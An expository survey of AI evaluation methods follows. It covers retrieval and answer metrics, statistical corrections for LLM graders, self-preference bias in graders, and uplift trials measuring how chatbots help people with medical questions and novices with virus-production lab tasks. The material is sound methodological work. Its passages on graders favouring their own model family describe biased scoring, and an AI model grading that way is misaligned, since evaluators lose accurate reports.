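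Samuel and colleagues recommend coverage scores as a substitute for testing full systems that takes fewer resources. Their results support this mainly for simple systems whose retriever and answers are scored for the same thing. In a test with videos, retrievers with better coverage scores tended to lead to answers with worse coverage (correlation −0.58) but higher accuracy. They suggest that the model relied on its existing knowledge of major events. Their correlations also describe averages on topics already observed, whereas Ghosh and colleagues tried to predict individual answers on new topics, which is much harder.

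A system can retrieve the right passages and still lose the answer before the text reaches the generator, so checking that text helps connect retrieval scores to answer quality. On *HotpotQA*, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document, *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retrieval success alone explained 8.5% of the variation in answer quality. Adding whether the answer was still present in the text supplied to the generator raised this to 25.7%. In 27% of the cases with perfect retrieval, the system dropped the answer when it cut the passages to fit a length limit.

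### Which links held

Only the selection experiment in Ghosh and colleagues' study follows the full chain from judgments to a ranking, a choice of retriever and the resulting answers. The training, prediction and filtering experiments each use GPT-4.1's grades separately, and a failure in one doesn't imply a failure in another. The "validity-composition problem" is therefore broader than Reynolds's non-composition principle, which concerns inferences that are chained together.

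New judgments did produce new rankings, but only TREC-COVID gives evidence that using answer support had an effect beyond removing data. That result can't serve as a premise for the selection experiment, which used different questions and retrievers, so the researchers rescored the retrievers on the competition's own topics.

After that, the two sides of the join between the choice of retriever and the answers aligned, but the choice still brought no clear benefit under the standard instructions. This is therefore a failure of transmission, and the instructions likely change how much the choice of retriever affects the answers. An evaluator who recorded the exact instructions in the conditions field would instead classify it as a mismatch, because the favourable result would be applied to a generator with standard instructions.

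Training failed at an earlier stage. The grades did not reliably improve the retriever, so there were no retrieval gains that could have improved the answers.

A retrieval score and the share of vital facts in an answer are different quantities. The fitted lines were an attempt to align the two, but they did not predict well enough on new topics to do so.

Filtering improved the evidence at most weakly, and whether better evidence led to better answers remains unsettled because one analysis measured answer quality by Qwen's marks and the other by Claude's. A claim based on Qwen's marks can't support a decision that depends on Claude's unless someone shows how the two are related.

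## Automated graders and the scores they produce

An evaluator who knows how often an automated grader makes mistakes can correct its scores, but nobody could do this when Qwen and Claude disagreed about retrieval filtering. Such a correction can validly combine the results of two studies, because one provides the scores and the other provides the grader's error rate.

In one study, people and the grader mark the same answers. Comparing their marks gives the grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers that it fails. In the other study, the grader alone marks a new system's answers, and the share it passes is the system's raw score. The human-labelled study has no data on the new system, and the raw score counts any incorrect answers that the grader passed by mistake as correct.

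### From a raw score to a pass rate

Let $\theta$ be the share of the new system's answers that are correct and $p$ the share that the grader passes. The grader passes correct answers at the rate $\text{sens}$ and incorrect ones at the rate $1-\text{spec}$, so

$$p = \theta\,\text{sens} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{spec})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

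Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

Suppose a grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 passes 70% of the new system's answers. The corrected pass rate is 0.5/0.7, or 71.4%. The change is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In 1,000 answers, the grader wrongly fails about 71 and wrongly passes about 57. If the same grader had passed only 30% of the answers, most of those passes would have been mistakes, and the corrected rate would be 14.3%.

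The denominator, called Youden's J, is the grader's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on incorrect ones. It is a link difference and shrinks gaps between systems just as those in the product rule for chains do. If J is 0.7, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7 points in the raw scores. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing graders by J for this kind of comparison in *Balanced Accuracy*. Dividing by J restores the gap but also enlarges any error in the inputs.

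### Carrying the uncertainty across

The corrected rate is uncertain because both studies are. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, for independent studies, as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers the grader marked for the new system, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the human-labelled study.

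With 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels in each class, the 95% margin is about ±6.3 points. An evaluator who treated the sensitivity and specificity as exact would keep only the first term in the numerator and report ±4.1 points. Grading more answers shrinks only that term, so the margin would not fall below ±4.8 points however many answers were graded.

The evaluator could have used the 400 human labels on the new system's answers instead. This direct estimate would have a margin of 4.4 points, and the chain's margin would stay wider than that however many answers the grader marked. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than a direct estimate. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85. They checked seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and none was accurate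 enough. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

For a single system, direct labelling is often the better use of people's time. The correction saves work when the labels already exist or when one set of labels can be used for many systems.

### What reusing the labels assumes

Reused labels give the right result only if the grader's error rates are the same on the new system as on the old one. This is the screening-off condition again, with the correctness of the graded answer as the intermediate fact.

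If the grader's specificity on the new system is 0.6, the true pass rate is 0.3/0.5, or 60%, instead of 71.4%. The reported interval of 65.1% to 77.7% excludes the true rate. Labelling more of the old system's answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) acknowledges that its own correction has this limit, since a larger human-labelled sample would not remove the assumption that links the sample to the target.

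Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error. If "old" and "new" mark the grader's rates on the two systems, then in large samples

$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{\theta\,(\text{sens}_{\text{new}} - \text{sens}_{\text{old}}) - (1-\theta)(\text{spec}_{\text{new}} - \text{spec}_{\text{old}})}{\text{sens}_{\text{old}} + \text{spec}_{\text{old}} - 1}$$

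In the example, the error is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.7, or 11.4 points. A grader with a J of 0.35 and the same change in specificity would produce an error twice as large.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models. It reduced the bias for every model, and their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But they measured the grader's error rates and tested the correction on random parts of one pool of labelled comparisons, so the test can't show what happens when the grader scores a new system. They call the assumption of stable error rates mild, though they warn that differences in the length or style of answers could break it.

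Other researchers have used the correction without testing that assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects a grader's estimates of how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. It takes the grader's error rates from human-labelled pairs that all came from AI reviews, and describes applying those rates to pairs of human reviewers as plausible but untested.

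### Whether error rates stay the same

Fiedler tested the assumption with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The graders received each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the graders' error rates on Qwen's answers and used those rates to correct both models' scores, as a team might do when comparing a new model with the one it already uses. The table gives the biology results with Mistral Large as the grader.

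| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.988 | 0.746 |
| Specificity | 0.395 | 0.348 |
| True accuracy | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Raw score | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Score corrected with Qwen's labels | 57.7% | 24.4% |

In biology, Gemma was actually about 5 points ahead, but the raw scores showed it about 13 points behind, and the corrected scores showed it about 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Biology is an extreme case because the grader was poor at that task. In mathematics the same grader was more accurate, and its J did not differ reliably between the models. Even so, the corrected scores showed Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were nearly tied.

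Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, examined many more systems. The main data came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which an agent writes a patch and the project's tests determine whether it works. Li took patches for 250 problems from 35 versions of one coding agent, most of them running different models, and had three graders judge each patch without seeing the test results. The share of failed patches that a grader accepted varied widely between versions of the agent, from 7.5% to 95.0% with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, from 9.5% to 90.0% with GPT-5 mini and from 2.0% to 69.0% with GPT-6 Sol.

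The graders accepted more failed patches from stronger agents than from weaker agents working on the same problems (average rank correlation 0.82). They also accepted more of the stronger agents' working patches. Both tendencies bias the correction in the same direction, so correcting a new version's score with grader error rates measured on an older, weaker version will usually make the new version look better than it is.

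Li then used each grader to compare 20 pairs of successive versions. Without correction, the graders' estimates of the change between versions were wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates increased the average error to 19.5 points and made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons. This happened partly because the error rates changed between versions, and partly because the typical J was only between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction magnified sampling noise. In simulations where a grader's errors did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

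The size of this effect depends on the grader. A fourth grader, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through the study. On the patches it did mark, the correction increased its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. The tests used as the reference also sometimes reject good patches. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample of failed patches that most graders had accepted, and it disagreed with the tests on 23% of them. These disagreements were no more common for strong agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern. Li also found the pattern in eight versions of a different coding agent, though on the same problems. The study has a single author, and its plan was registered only in a private repository.

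The type of task also matters, so error rates from one kind of task are a poor guide to another. On web-browsing tasks marked by experts, only 5 of 14 language-model graders showed reliable differences between agents, and the correction raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The graders accepted a failure on those tasks more often if other agents had solved the same task, whereas on coding problems they accepted it less often.

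In a set of simulated customer-service conversations, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks by the official measure, but 17.8 points higher when GPT-6 Sol was the grader. The official measure checks only the final state of the shop's database, while Li's instructions to the grader also asked whether the agent had followed the shop's policy. Claude repeatedly broke a minor rule against using a tool and replying in the same turn, and GPT-6 Sol cited that rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude conversations that the official measure had passed. The two scores therefore partly measured different outcomes. Human labels for one agent's conversations could not have corrected the other's score, because the agents had different habits.

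The correction can also fail because there are too few labels or because the grader misses too many defects. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity on one film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. If $p$ is zero, the formula can't give a positive defect rate, whatever the grader's sensitivity.

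An evaluator can check whether the error rates have changed, but Fiedler points out that this requires labels from each system, which reduces the saving. In the running example, the evaluator would need about 56 incorrect answers from the new system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 0.8 to 0.6. At a pass rate of 60%, people would have to label about 140 answers to find that many. Those labels alone would be enough to estimate the pass rate to within about 8 percentage points.

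### Graders related to the systems they grade

Developers often use a grader from the same family as the system under test, or even the same model. Such a grader might favour familiar output or overlook mistakes it would also make. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as graders of their own answers and found that 8 favoured them, 9 marked them down and 3 were close to neutral.

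Other studies found favouritism more consistently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own medical answers higher than outside graders ranked them, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested graders that handle images as well as text, reports a positive preference in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen models. Familiar wording may not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs that were about equally predictable to a grader, and self-preference remained on a coding benchmark and, barely, on a health one.

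The correction fails only if the grader treats equally correct answers, or equally incorrect ones, differently depending on which model wrote them. A grader that ranks its own model family's answers higher isn't necessarily doing this, because those answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can confuse bias with a real difference in quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for graders, comes closer to measuring the bias by comparing each grader's preference with human labels and with six control graders. Most graders still favoured related models.

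Li measured the error rates directly. On the web tasks, a Claude grader accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, and a Qwen grader accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often. But a Llama grader accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, and the other 11 comparisons were inconclusive. In the running example, a specificity 5.7 points lower than assumed would make the corrected pass rate 2.5 points too high. That is well within the margin of error and much smaller than the errors Li found between successive versions.

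Fiedler's second grader, Gemma 4 31B, was related to one of the models it graded, Gemma 3. In biology it passed 97.5% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Mistral Large, a grader related to neither model, had almost the same gap, so the cause was probably something in Gemma 3's answers. An evaluator who chooses an unrelated grader removes one possible source of bias but still has to measure the grader's error rates.

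Some conclusions hold across graders. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports that its comparisons of models stayed stable under several grading methods, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only grader. This stability is some reason to trust the comparisons, unless the graders share mistakes.

### Adding human labels from the new system

An evaluator who doubts that the error rates will transfer can have people label some of the new system's answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine a small labelled sample with many automated predictions without assuming anything about the predictions' accuracy. For a pass rate, people mark a random sample of $m$ answers that the grader has also marked, and the evaluator subtracts the average difference from the grader's overall score:

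$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here $\hat y_j$ is the grader's mark for answer $j$ and $y_j$ is the human mark, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the grader passes 70% of all answers, and its pass rate in the sample is 10 percentage points higher than the human pass rate, the estimate is 60%. That is the correct figure in the example where using the borrowed specificity gave 71.4%.

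A later version, PPI++, adds an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

The first term, $\bar y$, is the human pass rate in the sample. The bracket compares the grader's pass rate on the remaining answers with its pass rate on the sample. If the grader passes fewer of the remaining answers, the sample was probably easier than average, and the formula lowers the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even with a biased grader.

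This method mixes composition with direct evidence. When $\lambda$ is zero, it ignores the grader and uses the human labels in place of the chain. Fiedler proves that if the labels come from a different system and $\lambda$ is 1/J, the formula becomes the sensitivity-specificity correction, which is pure composition. If the labels come from the new system, they provide direct evidence of its pass rate and also measure how the grader behaves on that system.

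For the running example, the table uses variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and from Lee and colleagues. Each method uses 400 human labels, and all but the second also use 1,000 answers that only the grader has marked.

| Method | Source of the human labels | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | Earlier system | 6.3 |
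| Human labels alone | New system | 4.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, $\lambda = 1$ | New system | 4.5 |
| PPI++, best $\lambda$ (0.49) | New system | 3.6 |

By the removal test, the PPI++ result depends mostly on the human labels. Removing the grader widens the margin from 3.6 to 4.4 points, but if the labels are removed instead, only the grader's raw score is left.

Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity-specificity correction because prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled sample has a different pass rate from the target. Suppose an evaluator used the earlier study's labels, with 200 correct and 200 incorrect answers. People pass 50% of that set and the grader passes 55%, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 5 points from 70% and give 65%, instead of the 71.4% from the sensitivity-specificity correction. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered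 inference is more precise in large samples, but they assume a random labelled sample from the target. The choice therefore depends on whether an evaluator can get such a sample. If the only labels come from another system, the sensitivity-specificity correction depends on an assumption that failed badly in Li's coding data, and prediction-powered inference also requires the pass rates to match.

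Labels from the new system don't guarantee a good estimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points (95% interval 5.9 to 23.7) when the true lead was 4.8. Fiedler used one random split of the questions, so an unlucky sample could explain the miss.

The grader also saves less human work in deciding which of two versions is better. With 80 labelled coding problems per comparison, Li's intervals were 14.9 points wide using test results alone and 14.2 points wide with PPI++, a reduction of about 5%. Successive versions mostly succeed and fail on the same problems, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ, and the graders' verdicts were only weakly related to those differences.

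## Model tests and trials with human users

A grader's score, even after correction, describes only a model's answers. Claims about benefit or danger usually concern what people do with those answers, such as whether patients make better decisions with a chatbot or whether a beginner can carry out laboratory work that used to need training. A person has to ask the question, understand the reply and act on it. Two trials that randomly assigned people to work with or without language models show how much of a model's ability can be lost in these steps.

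### Members of the public with medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one scenario, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. A participant's list counted as correct if it included at least one of those conditions.

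Participants in three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per model and scenario.

| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a user | Best action chosen, model alone |
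|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than the people using models, at about 47% if calculated from the reported odds ratio of 1.76. People using models chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, not reliably different from the control group. A health service that compared the models' 94.9% with what people manage by searching would therefore expect a large improvement, but the chatbots made people worse at identifying conditions.

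### Where the correct answers were lost

Some of the loss happened because users didn't give the models all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

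More was lost between the conversation and the final answer. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but only about a third of the final answers included one. Part of this drop is due to the scoring rule, which favours longer lists. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. That is roughly 0.75 relevant conditions per conversation and 0.51 per answer. Participants therefore shortened the list by 40% and lost about a third of the relevant conditions, only slightly fewer than if they had removed suggestions at random.

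A different model led at each stage. Llama 3 scored highest when tested without users, Command R+ mentioned relevant conditions to users most often, and GPT-4o's users listed the largest number of relevant conditions. Command R+'s users listed the fewest. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that a model's score without users predicts which chatbot will help people most.

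By the removal test, the trial replaces the models' own scores as evidence about whether these chatbots helped the participants. The scores are still needed for a different conclusion, that people did not get answers the models could have given them, because it depends on comparing the scores with the trial's results.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out written scenarios. People who are actually ill might describe their symptoms more fully or, under stress, less fully. Professional training does not necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite earlier studies in which radiologists and other doctors working with AI did worse than the AI alone. Like lawyers correcting a draft, these doctors had to recognise which parts of the output to trust.

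### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Trials with people are slow, so developers would like a way to predict their results. Bean and colleagues tested two candidates, one of which was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. The MedQA score was higher in 56 of the 60 comparisons, which covered three models, ten scenarios and two outcomes. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, and several MedQA scores above 80% corresponded to user results below 20%.

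The size of the gap is stronger evidence than the missing correlation. With about 24 questions per scenario, an exam score of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points, which could hide a modest correlation. Most of the comparisons are also between scenarios rather than models, and the trial has only three data points on whether models with higher exam scores make better assistants.

The other candidate was a simulated user, an attempt to link a model's answers to people's decisions. A language model played the patient, asked a chatbot for help and then answered the same two questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so the simulation reproduced part of the loss. They chose the best action 57.3% of the time, about the same as the models alone.

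A simulation that always overestimates people's scores could still be useful if its scores rose and fell with theirs, because an evaluator could correct for the difference. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting lines relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores across the scenarios. For the choice of action, the slope was 0.33 (±0.25) for GPT-4o, 0.31 (±0.31) for Llama 3 and 0.20 (±0.38) for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that people did about 3 points better on scenarios where simulated patients did 10 points better. For conditions, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, and none was distinguishable from zero.

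When the slope is zero, the best forecast for every scenario is the average human result, which an evaluator can learn only by testing people. The simulated patients would then add nothing to the forecast. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 model-scenario combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

These results cover one way of simulating patients. A better simulation might work, but somebody would have to check it against real users first.

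### Novices in a laboratory

Developers and governments worry that language models could help people with little training make biological weapons. The extra success people have with a model, compared with other resources, is called uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, without a teacher or supplied instructions.

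The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, were off. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the model group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

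That result is compatible with models either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore neither establishes nor rules out a large benefit.

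Other outcomes leaned towards a benefit. In one basic task, growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the model group finished about six days earlier. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right.

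### Expert scores on laboratory questions

The models had looked much more impressive on written tests. One of the trial's authors describes an example in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's o3, one of the models participants could use, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on a set of such questions called the Virology Capabilities Test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

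Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people at an intermediate stage. Their novices also used either language models and the internet or the internet alone, but they worked on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

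The ratios of 4.16 and 1.42 can't be compared directly, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success at physical tasks. But together the studies suggest that models helped novices far more with answering questions than with finishing experiments. If an evaluator used the on-screen result to predict laboratory success, the outcomes would not match, and with the written tests the populations would not match either. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong.

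The researchers used benchmark scores to choose the models for the trial. The comparison between the two groups would be valid without those scores, but a claim about "the best models of mid-2025" would need them to show that the participants had the best models.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands

A common explanation for the weak result is that the tasks require tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys poorly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. If hands-on skill were the only obstacle, improving the written advice would make little difference, and the trial might still be a fair guide to newer models.

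In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge that explanation by reanalysing the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at one task that began with a planning step people could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who reached this step, the original coding counted 56 as having planned correctly. But many had requested both suitable and unsuitable materials, and then used the unsuitable ones. By the new count, only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked.

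Twelve people finished the task, 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared. This was also the only task in which more of the internet group completed the final step. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions better.

The reanalysis gives good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it can't show how much. If newer models had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This calculation assumes screening-off, which means that once someone has a workable plan, it doesn't matter how they got it. But people who got a good plan from an unreliable model were probably better than average at spotting errors, and perhaps at laboratory work too. In that case, 41% would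 be too high for everyone else.

### What a trial of 2025 models supports in 2026

The trial is weak evidence that a 2026 model will barely help novices, even if the models tested barely helped them. A 2026 model is a different system from a later period, and it is likely to give better advice. Even if the upper limit of 2.62 were firm for the models in the trial, it would not apply to a model that gives better advice. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk or the effect of models with additional tools.

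Other parts of the trial age more slowly. The internet group's results depend on what novices can do without a language model, which new models do not directly change. METR's post counts this baseline as one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about it. It is also useful for planning. With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is approximately

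$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a new trial of the same tasks would need about 320 people per group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Measuring intermediate steps or allowing more time would reduce that number but also change the outcome being measured.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for keeping evidence about AI systems up to date, records the configuration that produced each piece of evidence, its review date, and the components it depends on. A change to one component affects only the evidence that depends on that component. Under such a scheme, a major new model would trigger a new test of the uplift estimate, while the novice baseline might need only a check that it still holds.

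The medical trial is also becoming dated. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the journal published the results in February 2026. They describe their figures as a lower bound on performance, since newer models will probably know more medicine. But their results show that knowledge alone isn't enough, and they say it is unclear whether better models will lead to better results with real users. Anyone deciding whether to recommend a current chatbot to patients therefore can't assume either that it has fixed the problem or that the problem remains.

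METR's post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to cover each new model in between. A trial for every release is unrealistic, since four frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. Under this proposal, the two kinds of results would together support a claim about a new model's uplift, because the trials would establish how benchmark scores relate to uplift and the benchmarks would supply the new model's score.

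A single trial can't establish that relation, especially one whose participants could switch freely between models. Such a trial gives one uplift estimate for a mixture of models with different scores. Using separate groups for a weak, a medium and a strong model would provide more information, and according to METR's post, adding a model is straightforward once the participants have been recruited. Each group would still need to be large enough to give a useful estimate. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and its author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

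No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues still describe such studies as future work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks, in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The tasks use raw data from routine experiments, so they are closer to laboratory work, but they test AI agents without human users.

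### Biological-risk judgments in system cards

Developers have to judge a model's risk before such trials exist, and they publish their evidence in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For some time, they could rely on low benchmark scores, arguing that a model with less knowledge than experts was unlikely to give a novice much help. A high score rules out that argument, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because a model can have the knowledge and still fail to help.

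In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution. It judged that the model had not reached "CB-2", which concerns new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A company needs much less evidence to apply safeguards as if a capability were present than to claim that it is absent.

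The system cards combine several kinds of evidence. An Anthropic card from February 2026 lists written virology tasks, two uplift trials and red teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help. OpenAI's card for *GPT-4o*, a much older model, reports a randomized exercise in which experts and novices answered questions with or without the model. It also reports that the model alone scored 69% on questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.

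These studies appear convergent as evidence on whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but their agreement provides less support than the same number of independent tests would. METR notes in its post that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields, so five high scores may mostly reflect one general ability. The written tests also share a limitation, since none can detect a failure in the physical work.

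Uplift trials can measure quite different outcomes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with such a trial. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. More recently, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's notes on an Anthropic card, people assisted by Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in a virology trial, compared with 6.6 for those assisted by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

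Such a trial replaces a knowledge test as evidence for the narrow claim that the model helps people produce better written work. It can't replace a laboratory trial, because good plans and successful experiments are different outcomes. It could form part of a chain of evidence if someone measured how often novices can carry out plans of a given quality.

Comparison with an earlier model has a different structure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. An argument about biological risk based on this conclusion is a case of composition, because it needs both an earlier judgment that the stronger model's risk is acceptable and new tests indicating that Opus 4.8 is no more capable.

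Such an argument requires only a ranking of the two models, so there is no need to convert a test score into a level of risk. But the tests must cover the abilities that matter to people using the model, and Bean and colleagues' results show that models can rank differently when tested alone than when tested with users. The new model's safeguards must also be at least as good as the old one's. Any doubt about the earlier judgment also applies to the new one, so a comparison with Mythos 5 would be subject to the uncertainty that Anthropic acknowledged about that model.

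| Evidence | Claim | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests, expert red teaming and a plan-writing trial of one model | The model could help someone make a weapon | Convergence |
| A plan-writing trial of the new model | The model helps people write better plans | Replacement of the knowledge tests |
| A judgment about an earlier model, and tests comparing it with the new one | The new model adds no further risk | Composition |
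| A laboratory trial, and an estimate of how uplift changes the risk of an outbreak | The models change that risk by a given amount | Composition |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives an example of the last relation. Its forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The link from laboratory success to harm rests on their judgment because no trial could ethically measure it. Their risk forecasts moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results, but they also saw one another's forecasts, so the convergence can't all be attributed to the trial.

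For the newest models, the trial in novices may also test the wrong people. According to MCNAIR's review of the biological-risk determination for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already assumes its strongest models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. The company's assessment therefore focuses on whether a model can replace expert researchers or substantially speed up their work, and low success among beginners is not evidence about that. The reviewers ask for more evaluations with human participants and for independent risk assessments. In its post, METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

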